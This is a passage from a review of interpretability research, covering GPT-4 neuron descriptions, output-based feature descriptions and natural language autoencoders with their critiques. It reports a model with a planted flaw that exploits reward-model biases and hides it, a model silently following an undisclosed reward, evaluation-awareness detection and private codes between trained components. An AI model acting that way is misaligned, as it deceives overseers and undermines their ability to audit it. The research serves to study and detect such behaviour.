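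OpenAI acknowledged several limits of the method. A neuron may respond to too many things for a short description, or to something people have no word for. The descriptions also cover only the text that activates a neuron, not the neuron's effect on the output. For example, a neuron that is active on full stops might help the model capitalise the next word or count sentences. Because the score measures a correlation, even a high-scoring description could fail on unfamiliar text.

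### A perfect score for a wrong description

Leo Gao discovered a "don't stop" neuron during the OpenAI project and was the first to notice that GPT-4's descriptions tended to be too broad. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a unit that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose its activation is 1 in those two cases, or slightly higher after "don't", and 0 everywhere else.

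The five top excerpts then all contain "don't stop". Suppose each contains it once, and the five random excerpts don't contain "stop". For comparison, take 100 new excerpts that each contain "stop" once. It follows "don't" in six of them and "won't" in four, and in the other 90 it appears in phrases like "bus stop".

| Description | Score on the ten selected excerpts | Score on the 100 new excerpts | Precision on new excerpts (fitting words that are active) | Recall on new excerpts (active words that fit) |
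|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "stop" | 1 | 0.31 | 10% | 100% |
| "Stop" after "don't" | 1 | 0.77 | 100% | 60% |

Random excerpts rarely reveal the first error. If one excerpt in 1,000 mentions a bus stop or something similar, the chance that at least one of five random excerpts does is about 0.5% (1 − 0.999⁵). Oikarinen and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested correlations on inputs chosen partly for high activation.

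Calculating one correlation for all ten excerpts together has a further problem. Much of the variation is between the excerpts that activate the neuron and those that don't, so a simulator can score well by telling the two kinds apart. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reanalysed 400 of the neurons and found that a predictor with information about whole excerpts but not individual tokens outscored GPT-4's simulations. The descriptions do contain some information, though. In the same paper, a newer simulator's score fell to 0.017 when it was given the descriptions of the wrong neurons.

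### All and only the text that fits

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examined 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with a score of at least 0.8 to see whether each is active on all the text that fits its description and on no other text.

To find text that fits a description but doesn't activate the neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases for each description and put each one in a sentence. To find text that activates the neuron but doesn't fit the description, they searched a large corpus for phrases that activate the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge which ones fit. They checked the results by hand and removed sentences that were wrong or ambiguous.

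Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50. So even among GPT-4's most confident descriptions, about a third of the phrases that fit a description didn't activate the neuron, and half of the phrases that activated the neuron didn't fit the description. The F1-score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56, compared with 0.00 when Huang and colleagues paired descriptions with random neurons. Descriptions that GPT-4 scored higher didn't do better (a correlation of −0.1), although all the scores lay between 0.8 and 1, which makes a relationship hard to detect.

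The label "days of the week" has both kinds of error. The neuron was active on "Wednesday" in "every Wednesday evening", but not on a "Thursday" at the start of a sentence. It was consistently active on "Google" and "Facebook" after "on". GPT-4 described another neuron as responding to small or minor changes, but that neuron was about as active on "major" and "enormous".

Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero, so weak responses to unrelated text lower the recall as much as strong ones do. OpenAI claimed only that such descriptions account for most of a neuron's strongest activations, so one could reasonably defend the recall figure because the test is stricter than that claim. But the same rule makes high precision easier to achieve, since even a weak response to a fitting phrase counts as a success, and precision was still only 0.64.

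### Swapping a neuron's activation between inputs

As with the label for the beak unit, even a perfect description can't show that the model uses the neuron. Bills and colleagues did try a test that involves the output. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in their seminar notes *Automated Interpretability*, give the score as

1 − E[D(simulated)] / E[D(mean)]

Here D(simulated) is how much the model's next-token probabilities change when simulated activations replace the neuron's real ones, and D(mean) is how much they change when the neuron's average activation replaces the real ones. A perfect simulation scores 1. The test took a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly relied on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. Because the score is a ratio, even a neuron that barely affects the output can score 1.

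Huang and colleagues' second test checks whether changing the neuron changes the concept in the output. Their example is a description that mentions years. The model processes "The year after 2000 is", and the researchers record the neuron's activation. The model then processes "The year after 2023 is" with the neuron set to the recorded value. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

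Huang and colleagues chose a few common concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, which appear in 27% of GPT-4's descriptions. The tasks included naming a country's capital and converting miles to kilometres, and GPT-2 XL could do all of them. Swapping a single neuron is unlikely to change such an answer, so they swapped groups, starting with the 1% of neurons whose descriptions of the concept scored highest and working up to 100%. For comparison, they also swapped random groups, and groups whose activations best distinguished the concept from other text in the test sentences.

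On most tasks, swapping the neurons that GPT-4 had described most confidently changed the answer about as often as swapping random ones. Swapping neurons with descriptions about numbers changed it more often than that, but much less often than swapping neurons chosen by activation. In the first layer, swapping the top 20% of neurons ranked by activation had 80% of the effect of swapping them all. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer in the expected way.

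The groups chosen by activation had an advantage because the researchers had selected them using the test sentences. A neuron that detects numbers might also be useful for something other than converting miles. The result therefore doesn't show that the descriptions are wrong about what activates the neurons. But someone who used the descriptions to decide which neurons to change in order to edit how GPT-2 XL handles capital cities would probably do no better than by picking at random.

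### Describing what a unit does to the output

One remedy is to base the description on the output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) present two ways of doing this in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. When a unit is active, it adds a fixed vector v to the model's internal state. The first method, VocabProj, computes

t = U · LayerNorm(v)

where U is the matrix that turns the model's final state into a score for each token, and LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies just before that. GPT-4o mini then describes the tokens with the highest and lowest values in t. The second method, TokenChange, holds the unit at a high activation while the model reads 32 short passages, and describes the tokens whose scores change most.

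Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested these descriptions on neurons and on units of sparse autoencoders, the kind of network that TEXTER uses for transformers. In the input test, a language model writes sentences that should activate the unit and sentences that shouldn't. In the output test, the researchers amplify the unit while the model writes, and a language model picks the resulting text from three sets. The other two sets come from amplifying different units.

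Descriptions based on activating text usually did better on the input test than descriptions based on the output, but worse on the output test. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the descriptions based on activating text passed the input test 86% of the time, compared with 71% for VocabProj and 74% for TokenChange. For autoencoder units in Gemma 2 2B, they passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 57% for VocabProj and 33% for guessing. Combining all three sources generally gave the best results on both tests.

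The two kinds of description can both be right and still differ. One unit is active on text about business and competition, and amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, these facts suggest that the unit promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which a reader couldn't infer from either description alone. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two descriptions for each of 100 units that had passed both tests, and judged 41% of the pairs similar and 13% unrelated. In the remaining pairs, one description was a more general version of the other, or the two complemented each other.

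The output test amplifies units well beyond their usual activations, so it shows what a unit can make the model produce, which may differ from what the unit contributes to ordinary text. TokenChange has an advantage on this test because it also amplifies units to describe them.

### The same scores from a random network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the weight randomisation test to language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B described 100 units from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were ones that activate the unit. This test takes less compute than simulation, and its scores correlate with simulation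 scores.

In the largest model, the trained and random versions got similar scores. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave every token, such as "stop", a new random vector each time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

These descriptions may well be correct. A random network still turns a given token into the same vector each time, and an autoencoder can devote a unit to that token. A description like "the word 'stop'" would then fit the unit exactly. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each unit's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if the units there respond to more abstract things, but in the random models it stayed low. The trained and random models' units therefore differed in a way that the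 scores did not reflect.

Heap and colleagues didn't test GPT-2's neurons, but their result suggests caution about the highest scores that GPT-4's descriptions received. The neurons with those scores are mostly in the early layers, where a neuron may respond to little more than particular tokens. A good description of such a neuron gives little information about what the model has learned to do.

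### Splitting a neuron's weights

A method from April 2026 looks for the separate concepts in a neuron without running the model on any text. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, start from a neuron's weight vector w and search for a nearby vector v that maximises

λ · log(1 + K(vU)) + cos(v, w)

The product vU gives a value for each token in the vocabulary, as in VocabProj. K is the kurtosis of these values, which is high when a few tokens have extreme values and the rest are close to average. The cosine keeps v similar to w, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. After finding one such vector, or "channel", the method masks its most extreme tokens and searches again, 50 times in all.

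The kurtosis term acts as a prior that favours directions a few words can describe, so Avrahamy and colleagues had to check whether the channels match what the neuron does when the model runs. They had a language model describe each channel from its top tokens and some activating text, then write sentences that did or did not fit the description. A channel passed if the neuron was significantly more active on the fitting sentences. In two layers each of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B, 46% to 71% of the channels passed, compared with 33% to 49% of concepts from sparse autoencoders.

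They also removed single channels from the neuron's input weights. The neuron's activation fell towards zero on text that belonged to the removed channel, and hardly changed on other text. The fall is partly a result of the method, because a text belongs to whichever channel its activations align with most, and removing that channel removes their contribution. The small change on other text is better evidence that the neuron responds to several separate things.

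Descriptions that combine many channels also beat an elaborate method based on activating text. When a language model judged which description better explained why a neuron was active on a given text, it chose the combined one in 63% to 69% of comparisons for moderately strong activations. But every text in this comparison activated the neuron, so a description that listed too many things would not have been penalized. The result therefore measures recall but not precision.

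### The description, the neuron or the language

GPT-4's writing is only part of the problem. Lee and colleagues tried four simpler ways of presenting the excerpts to GPT-4, and the average score for random neurons stayed at about 0.12 with each. Descriptions by people scored somewhat higher than GPT-4's but were also poor. Still, some descriptions could clearly be better. For example, "names after the word 'on'" is no harder to write than "days of the week" and would probably fit that neuron more closely.

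There is stronger evidence against the neuron as the unit of analysis. Huang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell whether a text fits a description from the activations of several neurons in a layer. They used either the neurons with the most similar descriptions or random ones:

| Number of neurons | F1-score, similar descriptions | F1-score, random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
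| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

With 16 neurons, the choice of neurons hardly matters, so information about a concept must be spread widely across the layer. Natural language autoencoders describe a whole activation vector, so nobody has to choose a neuron. Bills and colleagues instead searched for combinations of neurons that GPT-4 could describe well. In one layer, these combinations scored 0.72 on average, compared with 0.15 for single neurons. However, they had chosen the combinations to maximise that score, and Heap and colleagues' experiments with random networks show that a unit can be easy to describe without reflecting anything the model has learned.

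A neuron can also seem to respond to unrelated things because people are thinking in the wrong terms. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a network that multiplies two numbers using

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

Some of its neurons would respond to x + y. Someone who varied x and y separately would conclude that each of these neurons detects two different things, although "the sum" describes it exactly.

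Huang and colleagues also doubt that English is a good medium for such descriptions. One neuron's label is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether a question mark should activate the neuron. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the vague phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues suggest using a programming language instead, which would be precise but readable only by people with training.

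Vagueness can't explain most of the errors they measured, though, because they removed the ambiguous sentences before calculating precision and recall. Even if GPT-4 had given a precise explanation, such as a short program that recognises the seven days of the week, it would have been wrong about the same Thursday example.

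## Sentences checked by rebuilding the activation: natural language autoencoders

GPT-4's descriptions of neurons were tested on whether they predicted when a single neuron is active. A description of a whole activation vector can instead be tested on whether a second model can rebuild the vector from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic built a method around this test in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Chalnev had independently published a very similar method two months earlier, in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*. The rebuilt vector is often close to the original, even when most of the claims in the description are false.

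### From an activation to text and back

The method starts from a target model and one of its layers, usually about two-thirds of the way through. As the model reads a text, this layer produces a vector h for each token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every vector to length 1 and train two copies of the target model:

1. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt in which h takes the place of one token's usual vector. It writes a text of under 500 tokens about what h seems to contain.
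2. The reconstructor is a copy of the target model that stops at the chosen layer. It reads only the verbaliser's text and outputs a vector ĥ.

Training minimises the average squared distance between the two vectors,

L = E‖h − ĥ‖²

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If guessing the average had an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions had an error of 0.15, for example, the FVE would be 0.7.

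The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes a text more likely if it leads to a better reconstruction. Training failed when both started as unmodified copies of the target model, because the verbaliser had never received an activation vector as input and wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on descriptions by Claude Opus 4.5, which read snippets of text and described what a language model would probably use to predict the next words. This warm start gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

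L has no term for truth, so a false sentence can score well if the reconstructor maps it to a vector near h. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. The warm start doesn't guarantee truth either, because Claude saw only the snippets and had to guess what a model would do with them.

To test whether the texts carried a hidden code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE dropped only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

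### Steering with an edited text

The reconstructor also lets researchers intervene by editing a sentence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of this line, before the model had written anything, the verbaliser's text repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The model then wrote a second line ending with "rabbit".

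The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, along with "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation:

Δ = ĥ_edited − ĥ_original

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. When α was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and mostly used "mouse" or "house". The steering succeeded about half the time, and some lines came out oddly, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the vector for the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. It did work on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder trained on the layer where earlier research had located the planning of rhymes.

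A vector made from a text full of mice might just make the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt offered Opus 4.6 a small reward for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbaliser's text and steered with the difference between the vectors made from the two versions. The model then became much more likely to give an odd number. The edit contained no numbers, so it must have worked less directly than by making a word in the text more likely.

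This result is fragile. The size of the reward greatly affected how often the model chose even numbers, and the experiment does not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface. The comparison was also with a random vector, which is easy to beat. Vectors from unrelated edits would be a harder comparison. In a later test on competition mathematics, researchers took 65 problems that Gemma 3 27B had answered wrongly, edited the apparent mistake out of each text and steered the model with the difference. This corrected 11 answers, but vectors from randomly chosen other problems corrected 10.

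### From a text to the cause of a fault

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the answer was in Russian, and the verbaliser's texts had described the user as Russian well before the prompt mentioned vodka. Changing "vodka" to "champagne" didn't stop the model from answering in Russian. In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the texts mentioned that language long before the model used it and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

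Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language. They searched the training data and found some. This is good evidence that the verbaliser's texts can point to a real cause, because the faulty examples can be confirmed without relying on the verbaliser.

The texts also helped AI agents audit a version of Haiku 3.5 with a planted flaw. The model had learned to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the root cause of this behaviour without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help agents find it.

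Several details limit this result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues extended an earlier study's grading rules to credit evidence from a model's internals, which is reasonable but favours tools that supply such evidence. Autoencoders for a later layer produced no mention of reward models. When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, the search worked well on its own and the autoencoder added nothing.

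A third use is to detect whether a model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the texts for 50 tokens of each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the texts mentioned a test. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions and more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model's own output never expressed a suspicion of being tested. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate.

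Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use, but a state that responds to artificial-sounding prompts or benchmark formats would differ in the same way. The experiments therefore don't confirm the more specific claim that the model believes it is being tested, and nobody can observe that belief directly.

### True themes and invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the theme of a passage were true more often than claims about names or details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser correctly identified the subject but wrongly added that the passage cited the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". Most false claims were, like this one, related to the passage. Claims that appeared in the texts for several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true.

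The researchers then deleted single claims and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting related false claims worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both patterns were noisy, so the effect of one deletion is weak evidence about the deleted claim. The share of false claims stayed about the same during training, although one would still expect it to fall gradually.

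In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders for three open models and found that the share of claims the source text didn't support rose as reconstruction improved. This differs from Anthropic's result, possibly because the two groups used different models or judged the claims differently.

They also tested Anthropic's released autoencoders. A language model that saw only the verbaliser's text answered questions about the original passage, such as its topic or tense, then picked the passage's true continuation from ten options. Another judge compared each claim with the passage.

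| Target model | Questions answered correctly | Continuation picked correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

A text can thus be very informative even when most of its claims lack support. The last column probably overstates the error rate somewhat, because the judge saw only the passage up to the token in question and could count a correct claim about what the model was about to write as unsupported. Other claims were certainly wrong, as when a passage gave a performer's real name and the text offered three different names, all incorrect.

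### Starting from implausible descriptions

An experiment in the summer of 2026 tested how much the texts depend on the warm start. The researchers used Anthropic's code to train autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B and changed only the descriptions that Claude wrote.

In one version, every description ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbaliser reliably added this sentence. Reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps, about an eighth of the training. In another version, Claude added affectionate references to Carthage throughout its descriptions, and these references had almost disappeared after 200 steps. This makes sense, because a remark that appears regardless of the activation cannot help rebuild it.

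The researchers then had Claude write descriptions that were implausible for the text. After training, Claude Opus 4.8 judged the verbaliser's claims about 1,000 new texts.

| Warm start | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims after full training | Final FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary descriptions | 21% | 7.6% | 0.70 |
| Implausible descriptions | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.68 |

The ordinary autoencoder made plausible claims roughly eleven times as often, but its reconstructions were hardly better. Reinforcement learning also made its claims less plausible than they were after the warm start.

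The final token may be part of the explanation. Even when told to invent things, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly. The last paragraph of each description is about this word, and deleting that paragraph harms reconstruction far more than deleting the others. An autoencoder whose warm start used only these last paragraphs reached an FVE of 0.67. Another possibility is that the false claims vary with the passage in a consistent way. If the verbaliser always wrote "naval battle" for recipes, the reconstructor could learn that "naval battle" means a recipe.

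The experiment used one small, fairly old model and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's setup. Larger models may do much better. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% about details. But its autoencoder's FVE was only 0.61, so the autoencoder with better reconstructions again produced less plausible texts.

### Identifying an activation and describing it

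This is what we would expect if reconstruction shows only that a text identifies an activation, as Šekrst and Geld object. Their example is a text which says that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that this state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim. If the second were removed, or replaced with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new wording changed the reconstructed vector.

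For the imaginary waterbird classifier, the explanations "beak and water, and the beak decides" and "beak and water, and the water decides" can both be used to rebuild the activation correctly. Only the second is true, because of the weights in the scoring head, which are not part of the activation. Similarly, the vector at one layer of a language model doesn't include what later layers will do with it. The verbaliser is a full copy of the model and may contain some information about those layers, but the reconstruction score wouldn't reward it for describing their effect correctly.

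The deletion results fit the argument. Deleting a related false claim lowered the score more than deleting an unrelated one, whereas a score that measured truth would treat all false claims alike. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted only claims about the passage, so they did not test claims about what the model was doing.

The steering results are the best reply to Šekrst and Geld. If changing "rabbit" to "mouse" changes the rhyme, the text identifies something that affects the output. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but point out that the evidence comes from running the model, and that the reconstruction score would have been the same without it. I think they are right, and that the rabbit experiment has a further limitation. The edit changed the animal, but both versions of the text described it as the likely end of a rhyme. To test whether the model was planning a rhyme, one could steer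 with a text that only mentions a mouse. If that worked equally well, the rabbit experiment would show that the model represents a rabbit at this point, but not that the text is right about the plan.

The edit from "reward" to "penalty" comes closer to testing a claim about the model's reasons. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take it as evidence that the text describes something the model believes. Šekrst and Geld suggest that the vector may simply encode the information that even numbers are penalised, and that the model responds as it would to a prompt containing that information. In that case the activation affects the choice, but it could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

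They propose using the same procedure on single clauses. If editing a clause doesn't change the reconstruction, the score is no evidence for that clause. If it does, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether it behaves as expected if the clause is true. This seems sensible if they also steer with vectors from unrelated edits.

### Changing one claim at a time

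Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, took 1,517 specific claims from texts by the released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, individually replaced each with a false alternative, and checked whether the reconstruction became worse. It became noticeably worse for only about 2% of the claims. The true share is probably higher, because a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing the texts did little harm to the reconstructions, but masking their content words ruined them, so the general subject seems to matter much more than the specifics.

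Dingeto also trained small autoencoders on artificial stories whose contents were known exactly. In all five ordinary runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed a private code, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. A separately trained reconstructor made little use of this wording. Correcting a false claim in such a code would make the score worse.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, compared whole texts, again for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstructor turned each text into a vector, and Denamganaï checked which vector was closest to the actual activation. The verbaliser's text gave a closer vector than texts about other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It gave a closer vector than versions of itself with one claim changed only 60.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the standard error was 6.7 percentage points, so the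 difference could easily be chance.

The first result is solid, but the second is hard to interpret because Denamganaï assumes that the verbaliser's text is true. Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims generated by the released autoencoder for this model lacked support. Many comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, in which case even a perfect judge of truth would have had to guess.

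Denamganaï found no sign of private codes. Rewording a text without changing its meaning moved its vector only 2.1% as far as replacing it with a text about another conversation. This agrees with Anthropic's tests on its own models, so codes like those in Dingeto's artificial stories may be rare in larger autoencoders.

### New ways to train

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the way training measures error. A text usually fits many activations. Let H be one of them, chosen at random, and let μ be their average. If the reconstructor's guess u has length 1, like H, then

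‖H − u‖² = 2 − 2H·u

On average this is 2 − 2μ·u, which is smallest when u points in the direction of μ. The lowest possible average error is therefore 2 − 2‖μ‖, which depends only on the average, μ.

Suppose there are four equally likely activations, pointing up, down, left and right. Their average is zero, so the error is 2. The correct description "left or right" rules out half of the possibilities, but the average of left and right is also zero. The error is therefore still 2, and training does not reward the description.

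Their alternative, Flow-NLA, has the reconstructor start from a noisy copy of the activation and use the text to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "up" and "right", the text "left or right" now helps, because it excludes "up". The usefulness of the texts stayed about the same, and the share of unsupported claims fell:

| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted, ordinary training | Unsupported or contradicted, Flow-NLA |
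|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

This is an improvement, but most claims still lack support. The argument about averages explains why training ignores some true statements, but not why it allows so many false ones. Lek and colleagues caution that the training runs differed in other ways, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to the new reward alone.

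Dingeto's remedy, called RECAP, changes how the target model is trained. While the model is learning, simple classifiers are trained to read chosen facts from one of its layers, so the model keeps those facts in a readable form. With the artificial stories, new verbalisers stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. With Pythia-160M, a small language model, 44% to 46% of the words the verbalisers reported were correct, compared with 6% without RECAP. A freshly trained probe read the same facts more reliably than the verbaliser, so it could be used to catch false claims. However, RECAP covers only facts chosen in advance and can't be added to a finished model. It also shows only what the activation stores, and in Dingeto's tests, changing the activation hardly affected the model's behaviour.

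Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, have a model reconstruct the original passage from an activation. A separate model then answers questions using only the reconstructed passage, so anyone can read it and see where an answer came from. Accuracy exceeded the best earlier method's by up to 17.1 percentage points on gist questions and 9.3 on detail questions. But the same language model, Qwen3-32B, supplied the training rewards and graded the results, so some of the gain may reflect that model's biases. The reconstructed passages also became repetitive. In 37% of passages from the best version on Llama 3.1 8B, at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats.

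### What the text adds to the input

People who study an activation usually have the passage that produced it, so they would learn nothing new from even a perfect reconstruction of the passage. Chalnev concedes that the information in the descriptions "is also in the original prompt". When a description does go beyond the prompt, the added content may come from the verbaliser, which is itself a capable language model. If it recovers a maths problem from the activation, for example, it may solve the problem and report an answer that the target model hadn't reached.

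In Chalnev's arithmetic test, the verbaliser missed information that was in the activation. It never gave the exact answer when the answer had two digits, although a linear probe could read the first digit perfectly from the same position. Probes also beat the descriptions on all six of Chalnev's classification tasks. A probe is probably the better tool for someone who already knows what to look for.

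In December 2025, Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* introduced models that answer a researcher's questions about an activation. These oracles have much the same problem. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that their answers were often too vague to be wrong, and that they confidently made things up when pressed for specifics. They are trained mostly to predict words near the activation, so they can answer many questions by paraphrasing the nearby text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports modest improvements from better training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could raise or lower an oracle's score by 10%. They prefer texts written without a question, because a question such as "Is the user Russian?" can suggest its own answer.

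A simple control is to give the verbalising model the passage instead of the activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) did this and found that, on some tasks, descriptions of activations seemed to add nothing to what the model could get from the passage. Success on those tasks does not show that a method reads anything from the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably do well on their evaluations, and they use the evaluations only to compare autoencoders.

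*Would this change your answer?* (2026) sets a harder task, in which a predictor reads a whole transcript and estimates how likely the model is to behave in a given way if something in the transcript changes. Some predictors can also query an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. A tool helps only if predictions are better with it than from the transcript alone. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) cites research from the same year in which such tools didn't improve predictions of this kind beyond what the model's written reasoning allowed. In its own experiments, reconstructing an activation better didn't necessarily reproduce the model's behaviour better.

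In the audit of Haiku 3.5, the verbaliser's texts sometimes included the name of a fictional Oxford study of reward models that the prompts hadn't mentioned. This seems to support the opposite conclusion, but the name could have come from the verbaliser's own weights rather than from the activation, because the verbaliser began as a copy of the audited model, which had been trained on text about the study.

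Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, largely avoid both problems. They used models that had learned to keep a secret word, as in the game Taboo. They gave the same input to each model and to the original model it came from, then subtracted one activation from the other, which removes much of what the input contributes to both. The verbaliser then described the difference. It was a copy of the original model, so it had not learned the secret word, but its descriptions still named the right word for most of the models. The most informative activations came from tokens before the user's message.

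This is the clearest evidence that a verbaliser can output information that is in neither the input nor its own memory. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also tested the verbaliser on vectors made by adding and subtracting the activations of single words, as in king − man + woman. The texts named the expected word, here "queen", 80% to 87% of the time. However, the approach requires access to the original model. It also did less well than the best existing methods at detecting emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
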